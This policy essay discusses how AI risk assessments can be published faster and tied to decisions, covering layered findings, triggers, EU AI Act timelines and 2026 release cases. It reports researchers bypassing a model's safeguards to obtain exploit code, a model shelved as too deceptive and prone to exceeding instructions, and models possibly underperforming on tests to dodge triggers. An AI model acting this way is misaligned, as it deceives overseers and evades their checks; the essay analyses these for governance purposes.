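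The same conflict is sharper for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that most countries lack the expertise to assess the leading models. These countries depend most on outside advice and lose most when it is late, but they are also the least able to comment on a draft at short notice. A body can reduce the problem without delaying publication. It can announce review dates months ahead, translate the most important parts of a draft, pay reviewers from poorer countries, and keep accepting comments after publication, with a promise to answer them. The UN resolution only encourages donors to pay for travel.

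### Publishing in layers

Facts usually need less debate than their interpretation. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticise the first brief from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which covered the Hugging Face breach. They object to the brief's choice of case, framing and proposed solution, and to the panel's lack of openness. None of these objections is that the panel got the events wrong. They argue that it treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical puzzle about AI. This is somewhat harsh, since the panel's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gave neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. But the announcement also called the way companies train AI agents the graver concern, and people can reasonably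 dispute that ranking.

The panel could have published an agreed account of the breach first, then taken comments on what it meant. Any assessment body can do this routinely by setting a separate review time for each part of a finding. The times below are suggestions.

| Layer | What it contains | Who checks it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | What happened or what a test measured, with the source | Two members of staff and whoever supplied the data | Two to five days |
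| Interpretation | What the facts mean, and other possible explanations | Four or five outside reviewers from several regions, including a likely critic | Three to six weeks |
| Confidence | How sure the body is, and what would change its mind | The full panel, with dissent on the record | Six to eight weeks, then every quarter |

Every version should show its number and its evidence cut-off. In the scheme used here, a number starting with 0 means the finding is provisional. The second digit changes when staff add or correct facts, and the first changes when the panel approves a new interpretation or new advice. The following invented finding concerns an AI agent that answers questions from the public. On day 0, its developer announces that the agent almost never reveals personal data.

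| Version | Published | Evidence cut-off | Facts | Interpretation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Day 3 | Day 2 | The developer reports leaks in 20 of 2,000 attempts (1%). No outsider has checked this. | None yet | Not rated |
| 0.2 | Day 16 | Day 14 | Outside testers got 18 leaks in 200 attempts in English (9%). | Draft: the developer's test may have been too easy. | Low |
| 0.3 | Day 19 | Day 14 | Correction: 17 leaks in 199 attempts (8.5%) | As before | Low |
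| 1.0 | Day 50 | Day 40 | New tests in Swahili gave 44 leaks in 200 attempts (22%). | Public offices should not give the agent access to personal records without a separate filter. | High that the leak rate is above 1%, low on the rate in other languages |
| 2.0 (final) | Day 140 | Day 138 | The developer has withdrawn the agent. | The advice applies only to the old agent. A new finding covers its replacement. | As in 1.0 |

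The first notice is useful even though it contains no advice, because an office about to buy the agent learns that the 1% is the developer's own figure. Version 0.3 keeps the cut-off of version 0.2, since a correction adds no new evidence. Its entry in the public log could read: "Version 0.2 counted one leak twice. The draft interpretation does not change." An outside reviewer asked for the Swahili tests during the longer review, and they changed the finding more than anything else did. With 200 attempts, the true rate is probably between 17% and 28% in Swahili and between 5% and 13% in English, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

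A provisional label should have an end date, such as day 60. If the panel has not reviewed the finding by then, the body should withdraw it or state prominently that it was not reviewed. Otherwise, people will go on quoting version 0.2 as if it were final.

### Signs that the checks have failed

Silent edits are the easiest failure for an outsider to detect. Anyone can save a report on the day it comes out and compare it with the online copy six months later. If a number has changed and the correction log does not mention it, readers cannot know what else has changed. A long log is a much better sign than an empty one, especially for a body that publishes quickly.

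Confidence ratings should change as evidence arrives. An auditor can count how many ratings changed between two successive editions. If a body has rated 40 findings on a fast-moving subject and no rating has changed in a year, it is probably copying the ratings forward. Ratings that only rise are also suspicious, because some new studies should weaken earlier findings.

Dependence on developers' own figures is the hardest failure to avoid, because in the first days after a release there may be no others. A body should publish the share of its main findings that rest only on such figures. It should also check who reviewed the findings. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest, but disclosure alone does not stop someone from reviewing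 their employer's results. A rule barring members from checking findings about models that their own company makes or sells would prevent this.

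## Tying findings to decisions

A current, well-checked assessment can still go unused. It may come out after officials have settled their position, or nobody may be required to respond to it. The law may also set a threshold that takes months to change, whatever the assessment finds.

*Living evidence and adaptive policy* (Turner et al., 2023) explains that health policymakers usually need evidence within a short window that is hard to predict, while a traditional review takes weeks at best and sometimes years. The paper proposes combining living reviews with adaptive policy, in which officials commit in advance to revising a policy and decide how they will do it. Reviewers would keep one central review up to date and produce shorter versions for particular decisions. Officials could subscribe to be notified when a conclusion changed.

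The design is sensible, but the paper is a commentary and does not test it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has substantially tested living evidence on questions of governance or finance, which make up much of AI policy. Subscriptions also solve only the problem of late evidence. An official who receives an alert may still have no power or reason to act on it.

### Working back from the decision

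To avoid reporting too late, a body can start from the date of the decision and work back to the last day on which new evidence is useful. The UN's second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in May 2027, is an example. It cannot bind governments, so a report is most likely to influence them before the meeting, when ministries write their delegates' instructions. In the table, the opening date of Monday 3 May is an assumption, and the time for each step is an estimate.

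| Step | Time needed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| The Dialogue opens | – | 3 May 2027 |
| Ministries read the report and instruct their delegates | Four weeks | Report published by 5 April |
| Staff edit and translate the report | Three weeks | Text final by 15 March |
| Panel members agree the text | Two weeks | Reviewed draft ready by 1 March |
| Outside reviewers comment and the authors respond | Five weeks | First draft ready, and evidence cut-off, by 25 January |

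On this schedule, the evidence is 14 weeks old when the meeting opens. In that time, AI's time horizon on software tasks could grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. Studies also need to start well before the cut-off. A study that began on 5 December 2026 and took as long as METR's recent reviews of Anthropic would finish between 10 and 26 February, too late for the main report.

The panel could still use such a study in a two-page supplement, with a cut-off of 19 April and publication a week before the meeting. Few delegates could get new instructions in that week, so the supplement should only correct figures and report serious events. Ministries should know that it is coming so that they can allow for changed facts in their instructions.

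### Devices that make someone respond

A trigger is a finding, agreed in advance, that starts a review or an action. To be useful, it has to specify what is measured, what level starts the response, who takes the measurement and what happens next. For example, a health ministry could promise to review hospitals' network rules within 30 days if an AI safety institute finds that a public model completes half of the institute's simulated attacks on hospitals. Agreeing on the level in advance lets officials argue about it before anyone knows which company it will affect.

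Review clauses require reassessment on a set schedule rather than when a trigger is met. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to consider each year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require annual independent audits of AI developers, according to the Center for AI Safety. Scheduled reviews waste some effort when little has changed, but they can catch problems that nobody wrote a trigger for.

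A rule with an expiry date lapses unless legislators renew it. This forces them to make a decision, but the decision may have little to do with evidence. For example, an American law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats lapsed at the end of September 2025, when Congress failed to agree on a budget. Congress revived it in November.

A technical annex keeps numbers and lists apart from the main text of a law, so officials can change them without passing a new law. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, works similarly. It requires scientific assessments at least every four years, and member countries can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty. In 1990 they replaced a planned 50% cut in the main CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed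 countries to 1996. The science was only part of the reason for these tighter limits, because industry had also found substitutes by then.

A duty to reply is the least demanding of these devices. Under Britain's Climate Change Act, an independent committee reports on the government's progress by the end of June each year, and the government has to respond by 15 October. Ministers can reject the advice but must do so publicly. AI testing mostly lacks such a duty. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that companies have no obligation to listen to the government institutes that test their models.

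### The EU AI Act at the end of 2026

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Developers of these models have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Training computation is fairly easy to estimate before launch. But Bengio and colleagues reported that recent gains came mostly without larger training runs, so it is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do.

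The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that does not require a full new law. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, normally have three months to object and can extend this to six. The Commission can also classify an individual model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

The code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet their duties. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can organise a revision without new legislation. New testing methods should therefore be quicker to add to the code than to the Act. Signing is voluntary, however, so a company may refuse a revision it dislikes.

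The European Commission also recruited 60 independent experts for the Act's scientific panel. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* dates their appointment to 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties for general-purpose models took effect. Under Article 90 of the Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and the panel's reasons.

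An alert gives the Commission grounds to use its powers of investigation, but the article does not require it to do so. A deadline of, say, 30 days for a reasoned reply to the panel would make the Commission respond to each alert without forcing it to agree.

EU legislators have used the slowest device, a new law that amends the old one. The Commission proposed the amendments on 19 November 2025, and they took effect 250 days later, on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendments postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. From 2 December 2026, they also ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent.

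The Commission proposed the postponement mainly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. New findings about AI's risks seem to have had little influence. It is less clear whether anyone has used the faster mechanisms, such as the panel's alerts or the power to change the threshold.

If the next amendment also took 250 days, the Commission would have to propose it by 27 March 2027 for it to take effect before the postponed rules do. Evidence would have to reach the officials drafting it some weeks earlier, so a report in the autumn of 2027 would be too late, even though those rules would still be months from taking effect.

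### Fast decisions and their evidence

#### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter" (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

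According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordering the suspension gave no details of the security concern, and the government had given its evidence only verbally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

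Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models and found that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. It also found that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, attackers could still get the same help elsewhere after Fable 5 was withdrawn. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the public has to rely mostly on its account.

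The government's account is much less detailed. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed Anthropic's response to problems with the release. If that was the reason, tests of other models would not have settled the matter.

While the order was in force, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Researchers from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited his department's evaluation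 of the risks "now presented" by the models.

The evidence came in time to change a major decision within three days of a launch. But the officials also needed a comparison with models already on the market, and apparently no agreed rule required one. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on four criteria: how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A government could use these scores to set a trigger for action, if someone other than the developer did the scoring.

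#### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next release while the administration was still designing its testing framework, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. *GPT-5.6 will see a wider release this week* reports that the Commerce Department approved the public launch after more testing by CAISI. The model launched publicly on 9 July.

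The main findings of the UK AI Security Institute and METR on GPT-5.6 are public, but CAISI's results and the standard the model had to meet seem to have stayed private. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the 13 days of limited access prevented any harm, or whether CAISI's tests would have had the same results with less time.

#### OpenAI's own thresholds

OpenAI had set a trigger before it tested GPT-6 Astra. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

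OpenAI told Axios on 7 August that it could not rule out this level, and it paused some internal work (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It acted before it was sure, which is sensible when confirmation takes weeks. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. The threshold, several test results and a long system card are all public, so this is the best-documented use of an AI trigger among these cases.

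On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) adds that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, which is useful in a product but can also lead to unauthorised actions. Neither article gives the model's test scores or the level it had to reach.

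Jackson (2026) praises the decision in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* but objects that a private company made it. The objection is strong because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, and a company under more financial pressure might have judged differently. Companies already disagree about when to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some work in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough to continue.

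### Problems with triggers

#### Gaming and errors

A developer can game a trigger by keeping its model just below the trigger level, for example by training with slightly less computation than the law allows or by testing the model without useful tools. A model might also deliberately do badly on tests. An outside institute can make gaming harder by doing the measurement itself, with private tasks and more than one indicator. Developers have less reason to game a trigger that starts a review than one that bans a product.

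Secrecy is another defence, because a developer can't train a model to a test without knowing the questions. The US executive order of June 2026 keeps its test of hacking ability classified. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a measurable threshold of this kind is a better basis for reviewing models than President Biden's 2023 order offered. But secrecy also prevents independent experts from checking the threshold. A government could publish the threshold and the types of task and keep only the individual tasks secret.

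Even a trigger applied in good faith can, by chance, go off when it shouldn't or fail to go off when it should. Suppose a review starts if a model succeeds in at least half of its simulated attacks. The table shows how often this rule would lead to the wrong decision for models with true success rates of 40% and 60%.

| Attempts | The 40% model sets off the trigger | The 60% model does not |
|---|---|---|
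| 10 | 37% | 17% |
| 40 | 13% | 7% |

An institute could start with 10 attempts and run 30 more if the result is close to the level. It can check whether the level is sensible by applying the rule to last year's models. The level is probably too high if models that went on to cause serious incidents would have fallen below it, and too low if every minor release would have started a review.

#### Policies that keep changing

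The June order shows how disruptive a policy swing can be. Customers had Fable 5 for three days, lost it for almost three weeks and then got it back. Critics of frequent updates worry that policy will swing like this with each new result. But in June the government was not following a published rule for when to intervene. Such a rule would at least have let companies and their customers prepare. Axios' *AI+ Government* attributes the uncertainty in American AI policy to interventions in individual cases without clear rules.

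Slow procedures can cause uncertainty too. Garrigues, a law firm, notes that the EU published its postponement on 24 July, nine days before the original deadline. Companies had to keep preparing for rules that most people expected to be postponed.

Officials can update their evidence often without changing policy each time if they set one test score for tightening a rule and a lower one for relaxing it. Small changes in the score then do not move the policy back and forth. For example, a ministry might restrict a type of AI agent when it succeeds in 50% of simulated attacks, and lift the restriction only after its success rate falls below 30% in two tests in a row. The ministry should keep a separate emergency power for serious incidents that expires quickly, so that someone has to justify any extension.

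#### Whether better forecasts are what policy lacks

In *Powerless Predictions*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that the main shortage is in policy design. Writing in about May 2025, he said that AI policy had plenty of advocates and good forecasts but almost nobody turning the forecasts into political strategy. One of his examples is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Leicht says its supporters failed to allow for computation thresholds becoming less precise, and that this contributed to the veto.

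Leicht believes major AI policy succeeds mostly in short windows, such as the weeks after a serious case of misuse or the first visible job losses. He wants each organisation to bet on one forecast and build its alliances, staff and proposals around it. For instance, an organisation that expected job losses would work closely with unions, and could become almost irrelevant if the losses did not come. He accepts that risk because other organisations would have made different bets.

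The June order supports much of his diagnosis. Officials had a finding and the power to act, but no agreed way to judge how serious the finding was, and more forecasts would not have given them one. Still, good policy design depends on measurement. A trigger based on hacking ability is useless if nobody can measure that ability reliably, and in 2026 models became too capable for several of the best tests to measure.

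His remedy suits campaign groups better than public assessment bodies. A scientific panel that planned only for mass unemployment would lose the trust of governments that expected something else. It can instead prepare for several policy windows by keeping a short brief for each, covering the current evidence, the main policy options and the legal power each option would need. When an incident happens, staff would update the facts and publish the brief.

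### Whether faster assessment changes decisions

The clearest cases of findings affecting decisions come from direct tests. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses that the UK institute found in GPT-5.6 before the public launch, and its own tests led it to delay GPT-6 Astra and stop GPT-6.1 Astra. In each case the findings went straight to the people who controlled the release. These cases do not show how much speed mattered, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have done if the same results had arrived a month later. Cases in which a company ignored a warning are also less likely to become public.

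There is much less evidence that published reports on AI change government decisions. Research on other subjects suggests that assessments can influence them. In an experiment with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Jonas Hjort and colleagues told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters increase tax payments. This raised by ten percentage points the share of municipalities that adopted the letters. The policy was cheap and simple, so the effect would probably be smaller for a disputed rule about AI.

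Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues studied 73 trials that American cities ran on their letters and messages to residents. The cities later adopted the tested change after only 27% of the trials, and the strength of the evidence did little to predict adoption. Adoption was much more likely when the trial had altered a message the city already sent. An AI assessment body could apply this by writing its findings for a document that officials already have to produce, such as an annual risk register or a standard purchasing contract.

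A body can also collect its own evidence on whether faster findings affect decisions. Before it publishes a finding, it can ask the officials responsible what they plan to do and when they will decide, then later compare their answers with what they did. If it advises many towns or schools, it could send an update to a random half of them immediately and to the rest three months later. This would suit advice on ordinary purchasing decisions, where a delay is unlikely to cause serious harm, but a security warning should go to everyone immediately.
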